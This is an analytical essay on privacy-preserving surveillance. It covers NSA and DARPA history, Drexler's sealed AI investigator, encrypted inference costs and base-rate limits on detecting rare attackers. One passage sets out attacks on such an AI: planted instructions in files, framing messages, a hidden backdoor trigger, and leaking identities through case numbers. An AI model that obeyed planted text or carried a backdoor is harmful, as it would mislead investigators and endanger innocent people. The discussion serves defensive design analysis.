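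The objection resembles Judge Reeves's reason for rejecting tower dumps in 2026. In both cases, limiting what investigators would see did not make the search itself lawful.

### What happened to the encryption

On October 4, 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to collect communications data without the FISA court's approval, under a program that became known as Stellar Wind. The program covered the contents of some calls and emails, and metadata, the records of who contacted whom and when. The agency could collect metadata if at least one party was outside the United States, or if no party was known to be an American citizen.

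The inspector general's draft documents all this and says that NSA staff brought up the masked-chaining plan again after the attacks, while the agency was looking for ways to find terrorists inside the country. Hayden told the inspector general that the agency still had to follow its rules for minimizing information about Americans. He promised his staff that they would do exactly what the authorization allowed and "not one electron or photon more." Such rules govern how employees handle Americans' information, whereas encryption would have kept employees from reading the identities.

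The claim that Stellar Wind reused ThinThread without its encryption rests on weaker evidence. Loomis wrote that within days of the attacks, NSA managers ordered staff to build key parts of ThinThread into the new program and leave out the privacy software. Binney calls Stellar Wind a "bastardised version" of his system. Both men knew ThinThread well enough to recognize it, but they had lost a bitter dispute with the people they accuse. They also retired at the end of October 2001, within weeks of the program's start.

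According to a Daily Kos summary, two intelligence officials told the Sun that agency officials saw the encryption as unnecessary once Bush had approved the collection, because his authorization didn't require them to protect identities. The two sources were anonymous, so outsiders can't judge how much they knew.

Roark gave a similar account to Jane Mayer of *The New Yorker*, recalling that she had asked Hayden why the agency left out the privacy protections. According to the passage emptywheel quotes, he eventually answered, "We didn't need them. We had the power." The quotation relies on Roark's memory of a private conversation, and she was a critic of the program.

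The Defense Department's audit doesn't settle the matter. It examined how the NSA buys technology, and emptywheel (2011) pointed out that the known summary of its conclusions doesn't address privacy. Eddington sued for more of the records and settled in 2020, with 800 pages still classified.

The public record establishes that the NSA had a plan to mask Americans' numbers, that the Justice Department rejected it, and that the president then let the agency collect the data without a court order. ThinThread's developers and press accounts agree that some of its analytic software went into Stellar Wind. This seems likely, but no released document proves it.

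### The privacy appliance

DARPA launched Total Information Awareness in 2002 to prevent terrorism by finding its traces in data. The National Academies' *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) lists its parts, including data searching, pattern recognition, translation and, from early on, technology to protect privacy. While ThinThread mostly followed connections from known targets, DARPA had the much more ambitious goal of also recognizing unknown terrorists by patterns in purchases, travel and other transactions. OODA Loop (2003) described machines' ability to do this as unproven.

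In spring 2003 DARPA gave Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) $3.5 million to develop a "privacy appliance." Route Fifty's *Cyber Eye* (2003) describes it as a gateway that would enforce privacy rules on the databases that Total Information Awareness searched. Teresa Lunt, the computer security researcher in charge, said many people wrongly expected the government to pool everyone's records in one place. As she understood the plan, the system would query databases that private companies would continue to own (KDnuggets, *Teresa Lunt "Privacy protection device" to limit government investigation*, 2003).

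A search would have gone through several steps:

1. An analyst sends a question about a pattern, such as which customers of several companies made a certain combination of purchases.
2. The appliance checks whether the rules allow the question, and removes names, addresses and Social Security numbers from the answer.
3. It records the question in a log that the analyst can't alter.
4. If the anonymous results look suspicious, investigators go to a judge for permission to see more.

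Even with names removed, an analyst can identify someone by narrowing the questions until only one person fits. InformationWeek's *Putting Controls On Fed's Automated Intelligence Gathering* reports that the appliance would also make it harder to narrow a search to a handful of people. A minimum group size would be too weak by itself. Suppose an analyst asks how many people in a town bought a certain chemical, and the answer is 41. She then asks how many of the buyers were not 57-year-old women, and the answer is 40. Both groups are large, but subtracting one answer from the other reveals that exactly one 57-year-old woman bought it. In a small town, that may be enough to identify her. The appliance would have to log the first question and block the second, even if a different analyst asked it.

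The program was meant to find a few suspicious people, which was in some tension with the appliance, since that was supposed to keep analysts from singling anyone out. The judge would resolve this by deciding when the evidence was strong enough to single someone out.

The privacy appliance had better flow governance than ThinThread. In eWeek's *Privacy Appliance Is OK*, PARC said the companies holding the data would own and operate the device. An agency could therefore turn off the protections only if those companies cooperated or were forced to.

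The eWeek column *Privacy Appliance is Anything But* (2003) argued that the device would make "fishing expeditions" easier and damage customers' trust in companies. This objection is similar to Feigenbaum and Ford's worry about function drag, because a filter can make a search politically acceptable when nobody would otherwise have allowed it. PARC replied in the same magazine that DARPA was still investigating whether access to private databases would help against terrorism, and that PARC was working on how to protect people if the government got such access.

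### What Congress closed

The program was politically vulnerable. A jury had convicted its director, the retired admiral John Poindexter, over the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s, though an appeals court overturned the convictions. In July 2003 senators revealed that his office was also planning a market in which traders could bet on events such as assassinations and terrorist attacks. Poindexter resigned in August.

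Congress ended funding for most of the program's components on September 30, 2003, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Report on Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003). PARC had been working on the appliance for about half a year and had a design and a research plan, but nobody had tested a finished device on real intelligence work.

The law exempted certain counterterrorism tools described in a classified annex. In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in *National Journal* that two components had moved to a research office at NSA headquarters. The privacy research did not move with them. The prototype network for combining the program's tools was renamed "Basketball," and Genoa II, software to help analysts anticipate attacks, was renamed "Topsail."

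The law makes this a less clear case of keeping the surveillance and discarding the safeguards than it seems. Congress allowed the government to deploy the surviving tools only for military operations abroad, or for foreign intelligence conducted wholly overseas or wholly against people who weren't American citizens. PARC had designed the appliance mainly to protect American consumers, whose records the government was not supposed to search with those tools. It is hard to know from outside whether the agencies obeyed that limit.

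ADVISE, a later data-mining program, is a clearer example of neglect. The Department of Homeland Security ran the $42 million program on Americans' personal data from late 2004 until mid-2006 with little regard for privacy law, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US suspends vast ADVISE data-sifting system*. The department halted the program for privacy reviews only after it had used the data.

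### Whether stronger controls would have lasted

A common lesson from this history is that agencies drop privacy controls when they own them and using them is optional. If the former staff and the unnamed officials are right, ThinThread's encryption is a good example. The NSA had working software and could leave out the encryption without anyone else's consent. Cost is a poor explanation for that decision, since the developers had already built the feature.

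The privacy appliance is a poor example of this lesson. Private companies would have controlled it, and Congress closed the program largely because its members distrusted it. Better cryptography might have addressed some of their concerns, but not those about Poindexter's leadership or the embarrassing betting market. The appliance was vulnerable because it had its own small contract, so Congress could keep the analytic tools without the privacy research. The privacy filter would have been harder to drop if the tools couldn't run without it.

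The law also gave the NSA little reason to keep encrypting identities. The Justice Department refused to allow contact chaining with masked identities in 1999, but later accepted that such metadata processing wasn't electronic surveillance. According to the blog emptywheel, this change was probably a decision in 2007 and 2008 that let analysts follow chains through unmasked American numbers. An agency that gets no extra permission for hiding identities has to do it on principle, and managers who expect another attack within weeks may decide to postpone the protection.

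Giving the decryption key to an outside party might have changed what happened in 2001, but only if the NSA had no other way to get the data. Even if a court had held ThinThread's key, the agency could still have used the president's authorization to collect the same phone records again in readable form. To prevent this, the records would have to have been encrypted at the phone companies before they reached the agency, and the companies would have had to refuse to provide readable copies.

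Even then, a president could pressure the companies or order them to cooperate. But a key-holder outside the executive branch would at least have had to learn about the program. Vice President Cheney's lawyer drafted the authorization, and Hayden said that no one else from the NSA took part. He asked the agency's general counsel whether the program was legal only after Bush had signed the authorization. In *Reflections on the IG’s Role, Stellarwind, and the Information Sharing Fiasco*, a former NSA inspector general recalls that he took office in April 2002 and that Hayden told him about Stellar Wind four months later, when it had been running for about ten months. He warns that an inspector general who can't afford to quit isn't independent, whatever the law provides.

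## Proposals for a sealed AI investigator

Total Information Awareness was supposed to notice terrorists whom nobody had suspected, but the software of 2003 couldn't do it. Several systems that work today avoid that problem by looking for something specific, such as a listed pathogen or a known photograph. But Bostrom's argument for watching everybody is about a weapon that nobody has foreseen, so these systems couldn't be told what to look for.

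A general AI model could go through a huge amount of information about everyone, recognize almost any kind of preparation for mass murder, and report only that to humans. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early writing on nanotechnology, sketched such a system in July 2024.

### Drexler's design

Drexler wants to detect plans for hijackings, bombs or bioterrorism while "reliably precluding mass surveillance." The core of his design is only six sentences long:

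1. AI systems inside a security boundary have access to rich sources of information.
2. They can follow any clue, but they can report only specific "threat-identifiers."
3. Human investigators can ask only permitted questions, and only about a case.
4. The number and scope of those questions are limited.
5. Substantial evidence of a serious threat unlocks broader information, much as a subpoena does.
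6. Focused information goes to the people who decide whether to act.

Most of the parts of such a system already exist. Census offices limit the number and kind of questions outsiders can ask of their data, and banks search anonymized transactions for fraud. Drexler adds time windows, which can seal old records, and permissions that overseers can revoke. For the most sensitive steps, several parties would each have to use a cryptographic key.

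Unusually, Drexler's design restricts the AI's own work very little. A filter like the one PARC planned for Total Information Awareness limits what a search may look at, whereas Drexler's AI may look at everything but report only which case to look into.

He sees an advantage in reporting a threat without exposing all the clues behind it. This protects the people whose records supplied the clues. But it also makes the report harder to check, because an investigator who doesn't know why the AI flagged somebody can't easily tell whether the reason is good.

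### An invented plot

Drexler gives no numbers and doesn't say what a report would look like, so the details in this example are made up. Suppose a country with 50 million adults runs this system, and a laboratory technician decides to start a pandemic. Over eight months he rents a workshop, buys used equipment from three sellers, asks a chatbot questions that a student might ask, and orders material from a supplier that doesn't screen. He tells his sister that he is giving up his apartment. Each of these has an innocent explanation.

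| Stage | What happens | What people outside the boundary learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring | The AI processes the technician's records along with everyone else's | Nothing |
| Report | The AI connects the equipment, the workshop, the order and the chatbot questions | An investigator sees "Case 1147: possible biological attack in preparation" |
| Questions | The investigator uses three of her 20 permitted questions | The person has no license for such work, the employer didn't buy the equipment, and the workshop is in use. She still has no name |
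| Unlocking | A judge and an independent commissioner read a summary of the evidence, and each approves with a separate key | The investigator gets the name, the address and the purchase records, but not the messages to the sister |
| Action | Police search the workshop | The officers learn what is there, and the overseers get a log of every question |

If the founder of a small biotechnology company had bought the same equipment, the case would probably have ended at the third stage. The investigator would have learned a few facts about somebody she couldn't name. That is much better for the founder than a police search, though he would never find out about the investigation and so couldn't complain.

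A limit on the number of questions may not keep a suspect anonymous, because each well-chosen yes-or-no question can halve the number of people who fit the answers. Twenty such questions could narrow 50 million adults to about 48, and 26 could single out one person. The system therefore also needs a filter that refuses questions about identifying details, such as the suspect's street or date of birth.

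Time windows have a drawback too. If the system sealed records after 90 days, the AI could never see the whole eight-month plot at once. A window long enough to detect slow plots would require keeping a long record of everyone.

### The Cold War model

Drexler thinks similar arrangements could reduce tension between states, and takes the Cold War as his model. By his account, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other fly surveillance aircraft over their military sites, with limits on the number of flights, the timing and the cameras. (The treaty allowing these flights, Open Skies, dates from 1992, just after the Soviet Union broke up.) They also agreed to a limited number of inspections at missile sites and factories, and exposed the contents of their silos to each other's satellites. In the terms of his design, the cap on flights is a query budget and the restriction on cameras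 is a query filter.

These agreements are good evidence that enemies can gain from showing each other selected facts, but weaker evidence for a domestic system. Each superpower could refuse to sign, inspect the other, and withdraw. A citizen can do none of this with a government that reads her bank records. Missile silos are also easier to monitor than a technician's workshop, because they are large, few and hard to move.

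Drexler acknowledges that his design becomes more complex, less reliable and harder to trust as it grows. His main remedy for distrust is to make the monitoring system transparent, so that people who don't trust its operators can examine its design and operation.

### Nielsen's question and Buterin's devices

Seven months before Drexler's post, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, asked whether a surveillance system could make people freer. He calls Bostrom's solution extreme and suspects there are others. But he thinks it is worth looking for "provably beneficial surveillance," which would guarantee liberties at least as good as today's, leave most science alone, and still suppress catastrophic risks.

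Nielsen uses "provably" to mean with very strong guarantees, based on proofs where they apply and practical safeguards everywhere else. He thinks a mathematical proof of a claim about the real world is impossible. In the invented plot, cryptographers might prove that nobody can unlock the technician's name without both keys, but they can't prove that the judge read the summary before using her key.

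Nielsen doesn't offer a design, but he is optimistic because hardly anyone has tried to find a good one. Most surveillance systems get little outside oversight, rarely divide the work among people with different motives, and often have no effective competition, so he sees plenty of easy improvements. He is also surprised by how little harm Apple, Google, Microsoft and the NSA seem to have done, considering that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about most citizens. The comparison suggests that a large store of data doesn't automatically produce a police state. It is weak evidence of what a worse government would do with the same data, though, because the Stasi served a dictatorship, while those companies mostly answer to courts and customers.

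Two parts of his argument are also in some tension. He prefers safe surveillance to safe AI as a goal partly because surveillance is more naturally a monopoly, whereas a bad actor can always build an unsafe AI. Yet he also blames the faults of existing systems on a lack of competition. A single system could still involve competition if several rival organizations inspected it, each with something to gain from finding a mistake.

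Vitalik Buterin's 2025 proposal would limit what information leaves each device, instead of what leaves a national store of data. The devices would have open designs and the public could inspect them. They would output very little and delete the rest. A camera in a train station, for instance, might send the message "gun on platform 2" and erase its footage.

Inspection could work well even if few people did it. If someone secretly altered 1 percent of a city's cameras, inspectors who took apart 300 at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. They would still have to recognize an altered chip, which is difficult, and make sure that a later software update didn't invalidate their findings.

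This approach avoids a central pool of data, but it would probably miss the technician. No single device has information about all of the equipment, the workshop, the order and the chatbot questions. A camera outside the workshop, for example, would record only a man carrying a box. Buterin's devices suit dangers that are visible in one place, but connecting scattered clues requires bringing them together somewhere.

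A sealed AI could also monitor institutions instead of citizens. *Defense favoured coordination design sketches*, an essay about AI tools for cooperation, describes systems that would compare an organization's internal records with its public claims without giving any human access to the full data. It gives the example of the British Post Office, whose Horizon computer system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions. According to the essay, the basic technology is already good enough, but present systems probably could not search very large amounts of data without too many false positives. An oversight body seems a sensible place to try the method, because a public agency has a weaker claim to privacy than a private person and a false alarm would lead to an audit instead of a police raid.

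### What differs from the Panopticon

Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon also has redaction, oversight and an AI that does most of the watching, so these features of Drexler's design are not new.

Drexler's proposal differs from Bostrom's Panopticon in what the humans get. When the Panopticon's software suspects someone, a freedom officer receives live video and audio, while Drexler's investigator receives a case number and a few answers. Bostrom describes "vast office complexes" staffed day and night and mentions no limit on how many people the staff may watch, whereas Drexler's query budget sets one. The Panopticon's operators can choose to hide a name, but Drexler would allow a system in which an investigator can't get the name unless other institutions use their keys. These differences would greatly reduce the harm that one corrupt or merely curious officer could do.

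It is less clear whether the two systems would collect different information. Drexler says only that the AI has "rich information sources." If he means existing records, such as those of purchases, travel and messages, nobody has to wear a camera, and what people do in their own kitchens stays private. But someone who makes Bostrom's easy bomb leaves almost no records, so the AI would need a camera in the kitchen to detect him while he is making it.

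So the closer Drexler's system comes to handling Bostrom's general case, the more it needs the data that the freedom tag would collect. With the same data, it would differ from the freedom tag only in the controls on its output. Some of the harms that Bostrom concedes don't depend on the output. For example, a person who becomes guarded because a machine records everything she says would have the same reason to be guarded under either system.

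### One bit per person

Much depends on what the system outputs. The strictest limit that still allows an alarm is one bit per person per day, a 0 or a 1. For 50 million adults, that is 6.25 megabytes a day, about as much data as one or two phone photos.

A detector of this kind is a function *f* that takes everything known about a person, *x*, and returns 0 or 1. The limit restricts the size of the output but not the choice of *f*, so one bit could report whether a person is building a weapon or whether that person is a dissident. Secret police with a reliable list of dissidents could act on it without seeing the private data behind it.

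They may need even less than one bit per person. If one adult in a thousand is a dissident, the shortest message that identifies all 50,000 of them averages about

50,000,000 × [−0.001 log₂ 0.001 − 0.999 log₂ 0.999] ≈ 570,000 bits,

or 71 kilobytes. Any limit loose enough to let through a daily yes or no about everyone would let this through many times over. The operator could also change the question each day and learn 365 different facts about every person in a year.

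Query budgets have the same weakness. Drexler writes that rate controls "can block mass surveillance," which is literally true, since a government that could identify only 1,000 people a year would need 50,000 years to identify 50 million adults. But 1,000 people a year might be enough to cover the leaders of every opposition party and many journalists.

The limits on output therefore protect people only if somebody also controls what the AI is asked. Unlike SecureDNA, which could not reveal a dissident whatever it was asked, an AI that has everyone's messages and purchases can answer almost any question.

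It has also become much easier to change what a video detector looks for. Engineers used to have to train a detector on each kind of object. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union says that newer models follow instructions in everyday language. A camera owner can ask for an alert if children walk on the lawn, and can just as easily type "alert me if a Black man enters the neighborhood."

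The designers could fix the instruction inside the sealed software and require several keys to alter it. This would stop an operator from secretly replacing the instruction, but it would protect less against a change in what the words are taken to mean. If a government began to describe labor strikes at power stations as attacks on infrastructure, a later version of the model might learn to flag union organizers even though the instruction hadn't changed.

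Auditors could test the system on made-up people to check whether somebody had turned it into a general tool for finding dissidents. If they submitted 10,000 realistic profiles of peaceful activists and the system flagged none, they could be 95 percent confident that the true rate of false alarms was below about 3 in 10,000. In a country with 50,000 such activists, that would mean at most about 15 false alarms. The test would quickly expose this kind of misuse, provided that the auditors tested the version in use and the profiles resembled real people.

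### The data and the model inside the boundary

Limits on output also don't protect the underlying data from theft. The AI needs access to records from sellers, landlords and AI companies to connect the technician's purchases with his chatbot questions, and Drexler describes models with access to "raw data repositories." Anyone who broke into those repositories would have the most complete record of a population ever assembled, and no one could force them to return the copies.

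The records could instead stay with the companies that hold them, as PARC proposed for Total Information Awareness. But if their lists were matched with private set intersection, somebody would have to choose the lists in advance, which is the problem the AI was supposed to solve.

The model is another weak point. *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* describes a smaller version of the idea, in which two parties agree on a plan, a language model carries it out inside a secure enclave, and only the agreed outputs leave. As with a sealed classifier for chats, the parties can verify which model is running but not whether it does what they expect, which the proposal calls "an alignment-style problem."

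Ordinary mistakes are part of the problem. Stanley cites a test of one security company's video product, which gave some very impressive results and some very bad ones. Models have improved a great deal, but a sealed investigator's mistakes would be unusually hard to notice because the person who gets its report can't see most of the evidence.

People could also cause mistakes on purpose. The AI has to process whatever people write, so the technician could add a note to his files instructing it to treat his purchases as approved research. Someone with a grudge could send a neighbor messages designed to get her flagged. The attack on Clio similarly used planted conversations.

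Whoever trains the model could hide an instruction in it, for example to ignore anyone whose records contain a particular phrase. The auditors' 10,000 made-up activists wouldn't reveal this unless the phrase happened to appear in one of their records. Inspecting the model might not help either, since it consists of billions of numbers and nobody can reliably read a secret rule out of them.

A corrupted model could leak information through reports that look harmless. A ten-digit case number has ten billion possible values, enough to identify anyone on Earth. Simple, separate software should therefore assign the numbers in order, and the reports should use a fixed set of phrases that leave the model little choice of wording.

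Using several models to check one another would catch some of these faults, but a commenter on *Defense favoured coordination design sketches* warns that systems that rely on the same class of models will tend to fail in the same situations.

### Running the model on encrypted data

Fully homomorphic encryption could in principle remove the need for a pool of readable data. The AI would work directly on encrypted records and produce an encrypted report, and a thief who copied the data would get nothing useful without the key. Researchers can now run a language model this way, but only a small one.

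Most of the recent work uses Llama-3-8B, which Meta released in 2024. It has eight billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine how a model behaves. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) was the first to run it on an encrypted prompt, which took 43 seconds. The model normally fits in about 16 gigabytes of memory. Encryption would have increased that to 112 terabytes, about 7,000 times as much, but the team found a way to compress the encrypted model more than a hundredfold.

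The system in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) took 366 seconds to read 128 tokens (word pieces), or about 100 words, on a single Nvidia H100 processor. The system in *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) took 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. Writing is slower than reading, and *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reports just under 100 seconds per generated token. At that rate, a 200-word explanation of a case would take about seven hours.

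Without encryption, running the model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, or about two trillion for 128 tokens. An H100 performing 400 trillion operations a second would finish in 5 milliseconds. Encryption therefore makes the work nearly 20,000 times slower. Slashdot's *Intel Demos Chip To Compute With Encrypted Data* quotes a report that gives a similar range, saying encrypted computation can take thousands or even tens of thousands of times longer.

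Checking 100 words a day from each of 50 million adults this way would require about 55,000 H100s running continuously. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to about $19 per adult per year, well below the $140 in Bostrom's example. But this estimate covers only a tiny part of each person's records and assumes an eight-billion-parameter model, which is unreliable at identifying someone planning a massacre. A model a hundred times larger would cost at least a hundred times as much, and connecting clues from eight months of records would multiply the cost again.

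Analyzing encrypted continuous video would be far too expensive. Stanley estimates that a commercial model can analyze unencrypted video for roughly 10 cents an hour. For 16 waking hours a day, that is $584 per person per year, about four times Bostrom's figure. Even if encryption slowed the analysis only a thousandfold, the cost would rise to $584,000 per person. Covering 50 million people would then cost about $29 trillion a year, close to the annual output of the US economy.

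Encrypted computing is getting faster, though unevenly. For BERT-Base, a much smaller language model, You and colleagues cut the time on one processor from an earlier team's 602 seconds to 24.6. For Llama-3-8B, they cut it less, from 116 seconds to 85 on the same type of processor. Intel showed a specialized chip in March 2026 that is about 5,000 times faster at encrypted computing than its best general-purpose processors, according to The Stack's *Is fully homomorphic encryption cryptography's holy grail inching closer to mainstream use*. The chip's advantage over graphics processors like the H100 would be smaller, because they are already much faster at this than general-purpose processors.

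Even with faster chips, someone has to hold the decryption key. The experiments with Llama assume a customer who encrypts her own question and decrypts the answer. An investigator can't work that way, because the suspect would be the only person able to decrypt an alarm about himself. Someone else needs a key, but in the usual schemes the key that decrypts the result also decrypts the input data. Several institutions could each hold a piece of it, as SecureDNA's keyservers do, and agree to decrypt only the alarms. Encryption would then protect the public from a thief or a single dishonest institution, but not from all the key-holders acting together.

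Fan et al. and Jayashankar et al. also assume that the computer running the model follows its instructions. Encryption hides the data from the operator but doesn't prove that the operator ran the agreed computation. The operator could replace the question about weapons with one about dissidents, and the key-holders would decrypt a valid answer to it. To prevent this, the system would need a proof that the whole computation was run as agreed, which would also require an enormous amount of extra computing.

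For the next few years, a sealed investigator would almost certainly have to run in secure enclaves. Cryptography would be more useful for peripheral tasks, such as dividing the keys needed to reveal a name.

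## How well the systems could find a rare attacker

Faster encrypted computing would make a sealed investigator more private, but no better at telling a plotter from a harmless person, which is difficult mainly because plotters are so rare.

### One person in a million

Bostrom's figure of one undeterrable person in a million is best treated as an assumption, because it doesn't come from any count of such people. It implies 8,000 attackers in a world of eight billion. A detector that flagged 99 percent of them and wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of everybody else would flag 7,920 attackers and about 8 million other people.

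| | Attackers | Harmless people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 7,920 | About 8 million |
| Not flagged | 80 | About 7.99 billion |

The detector flags about 1,010 innocent people for each attacker, so anyone it flags is almost certainly innocent.

Bostrom's article contains a possible benchmark for how many false alarms people would accept. After "easy nukes" had ruined a few great cities, he expects strong public support for locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. This is a prediction about frightened voters, not a recommendation. If p is the share of attackers in the population, s the sensitivity and f the false positive rate, then

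innocent people flagged per attacker caught = f(1 − p) / (s × p).

Setting this to 100, with s = 0.99 and p = 0.000001, gives f ≈ 0.000099, or about 1 in 10,000. The detector would have to make a tenth as many mistakes about harmless people, and the police would still lock up about 792,000 of them.

The 80 missed attackers could destroy 80 cities, which is probably too few to devastate civilization by Bostrom's definition. If the weapon were Bostrom's pathogen, any one of them would be enough. A system would need a sensitivity of 99.9875 percent to miss only one attacker in 8,000, and even that would be too low in the pathogen case.

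Bostrom may also have overestimated the number of attackers, and the rarer they are, the more false alarms the detector raises for each one it catches. If one person in ten million were an attacker, instead of one in a million, the detector would miss only eight attackers but still flag eight million innocent people, or about 10,100 for each attacker caught.

A second test helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. Suppose the police give an equally accurate test to everyone the first one flagged. About 8,000 innocent people and 7,841 attackers would still be flagged, so roughly half of those flagged would be attackers. The number of missed attackers would rise from 80 to 159, because an attacker now escapes if either test fails to flag him. The police could instead give both tests to everybody and treat a person as flagged if either test is positive. On average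 they would miss fewer than one attacker, but they would flag 16 million innocent people.

Real tests are rarely independent. A microbiologist who sets off the first test by buying laboratory equipment may set off the second by asking a chatbot about viruses. If the second test also flagged a tenth of the innocent people flagged by the first, for reasons like this, about 800,000 innocent people would still be flagged, again roughly a hundred per attacker.

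Continuous monitoring also tests the same people repeatedly. If the detector made a fresh decision about everyone each day, with independent errors, it would wrongly flag about 31 percent of humanity at least once a year. Keeping that yearly figure to 1 in 10,000 would require a daily false positive rate of about 1 in 3.65 million.

Repeating a test does help catch slow plots. A test with a 2 percent chance of noticing a plotter each day would catch 99 percent of those who spent eight months preparing, again assuming independent errors. But a plotter who understands the test would probably escape it for the same reason each day.

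### Too few attacks to learn from

Banks can train software to recognize credit card fraud because they see many thousands of cases a year. In *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006), Jeff Jonas, an engineer at IBM, and Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a think tank, argued that terrorism provides no comparable data. They wrote that major attacks happen only once or twice every few years, and that each is planned and carried out differently. Searching for unusual behavior instead doesn't solve the problem, because everyone is unusual in some way and a terrorist could defeat the search by "acting as normally as possible."

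Jonas and Harper also discuss a list that Hank Asher, the owner of the data company Seisint, made in the days after September 11, 2001. He searched for people in America with characteristics, including religion and ethnicity, that he thought might suggest ties to terrorists. Five of the hijackers were among the 1,200 people he considered the biggest threats. Jonas and Harper point out that more than 99 percent of the names were wrong, even though the attackers and their methods were already known when he made the list.

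The list had a lower false positive rate than they suggest. It wrongly named 1,195 of roughly 300 million people, or about 4 in a million, far below the benchmark of 1 in 10,000. But it also missed 14 of the 19 hijackers, and a detector can always get a low false positive rate by flagging very few people.

Jonas and Harper would rather start with known suspects and follow their connections. American agencies knew before the September 11 attacks that two of the hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, had links to al-Qaeda. Al-Hazmi was in the San Diego phone book, and several of the hijackers shared addresses or credit cards. In August 2001 the FBI gave the search for al-Mihdhar to a single agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. This is a good argument for pursuing known suspects more seriously, but following connections would do little to find someone who works alone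 and has no connection to any suspect.

The policy researcher Kim Taipale answered them a month later in testimony to the US Senate, *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs* (Taipale, 2007). He agreed that a single test for something extremely rare will mostly produce false positives. But he said that real systems work in stages, and each stage justifies looking at more data about fewer people. When a later stage finds a real terrorist, investigators can follow the terrorist's connections to others whom an earlier stage missed.

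Taipale also thought software could learn from more common preparatory acts, such as identity theft and weapons purchases, and from red teams that study how terrorists work. Trying to avoid detection can itself be a clue. When British forces set up roadblocks in operations against the IRA, they often watched the side roads for drivers trying to avoid being stopped.

He argued that critics had set the standard too high, since even an imperfect test can show investigators where to look first. By that standard the imaginary detector is excellent, because it raises the chance that a person it flags is an attacker from one in a million to about one in a thousand. But investigators would still have to look into eight million people, and Jonas and Harper worried that such work takes them away from real leads.

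Several of Taipale's remedies work best against groups. He assumed that attacks large enough to endanger a nation generally still required some organization, which leaves connections that investigators can follow. That assumption fails for Bostrom's easy bomb, because its maker needs no accomplices or training camp.

The NSA did try to learn from a handful of cases. Slides from June 2012, published in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), describe software that scanned Pakistani phone records for people who behaved like known couriers, without following calls from suspects. The agency trained it on seven known terrorists and 100,000 random people, according to Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016). Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* explains that the NSA tested the software by training it on six of the seven and checking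 whether it could find the seventh among the ordinary phone users.

The slides in *SKYNET* give a false positive rate of 0.18 percent at a setting that missed half the targets. That would be about 99,000 of the 55 million phone users in the NSA's data. More training data reduced the rate to 0.008 percent, or about 4,400 people. This rate, 1 in 12,500, is slightly better than the benchmark, but the system apparently still missed half the targets. The estimate of missed targets is also nearly worthless because it rests on seven people.

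The Intercept (2015) reported that the slides' example of a match was Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist. The US government had labeled him a member of al-Qaeda, and his employer protested. A reporter who travels to meet militants may well have movements similar to those of their couriers.

### AI that needs no past cases

Current language models can recognize a plot without hundreds of examples, because they have learned a great deal about chemistry, crime and ordinary life and can reason about why somebody might rent a workshop and buy used laboratory equipment. This seems a good reply to the argument that terrorism has no pattern to learn.

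*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) provides some indirect support. In the study, language models used only ordinary text to work out which pseudonymous online profiles belonged to the same person. They found up to 68 percent of the matches, with 90 percent of their answers correct. The best older method found almost none. So AI can identify one person among many by reasoning about scattered clues, but matching two profiles is a much better-defined task than recognizing an intention.

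The closest direct tests involve employees who steal from or sabotage their own company. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) gave ten models 51 days of records from a simulated company, without any labeled examples. All ten identified both insiders who counted toward the main score, a disgruntled employee and a data thief.

Eight of the models also accused Chris, whose account the thief had broken into after tricking him over the phone. The other two cleared him after noticing that the suspicious session came from an unfamiliar device while Chris was working normally on his own device.

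Flynt also measured false alarms during a period before the insiders did anything wrong. Most of the models singled out 1 of the 48 innocent employees, and one model singled out 39. At a rate of 1 in 48, monitoring everyone in the world would produce about 167 million false alarms. The models had descriptions of the behaviors to look for, so the experiment didn't test whether they could recognize an unforeseen danger.

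In *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025), two models detected all four threats among 381 ordinary log entries. One raised false alarms just over 10 percent of the time.

A high detection rate can also come from a detector that flags almost everything. *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann, 2026) tested two fairly small open models on simulated company records divided into short stretches of activity. On the main dataset, the best setup caught 94 percent of the malicious stretches, and 49 percent of its alarms were correct. But 46 percent of the stretches in the sample were malicious, so flagging every stretch would have been almost as precise. The published figures imply that the system flagged about 86 percent of the harmless stretches. On a second dataset, with stealthier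 attacks, the system did no better than chance.

Several of these models were small or already old, and companies have since released much more capable ones. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the best detector possible today would perform. They show that models can find some threats without past cases, but none of the results comes close to demonstrating a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000.

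The shortage of past attacks still makes a detector hard to test, even if it no longer prevents anyone from building one. If the detector ran on 30,000 harmless people without a false alarm, testers could be 95 percent confident that its false positive rate is below 1 in 10,000, and a test of that size is quite feasible. To show with the same confidence that its sensitivity is above 99.9875 percent, they would have to run it on about 24,000 attackers without a miss, which is three times the assumed number of attackers. They would have to invent plots instead, and they couldn't be sure that real plots would resemble them.

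### What each system looks for

Detection is much easier when the target is specific. The table arranges the systems roughly from the most definite target to the least.

| Target | Example | Who gets flagged by mistake | What escapes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A listed item | SecureDNA | Researchers with a good reason to order it | Hazards not on the list, and orders from suppliers that don't screen |
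| A link to a known crime or suspect | The encrypted search of phone records | People who happened to be in the same places | A first attack, or a criminal who leaves his phone at home |
| A known image | Apple's 2021 plan | Owners of photos that resemble listed ones | New images, and photos kept out of iCloud |
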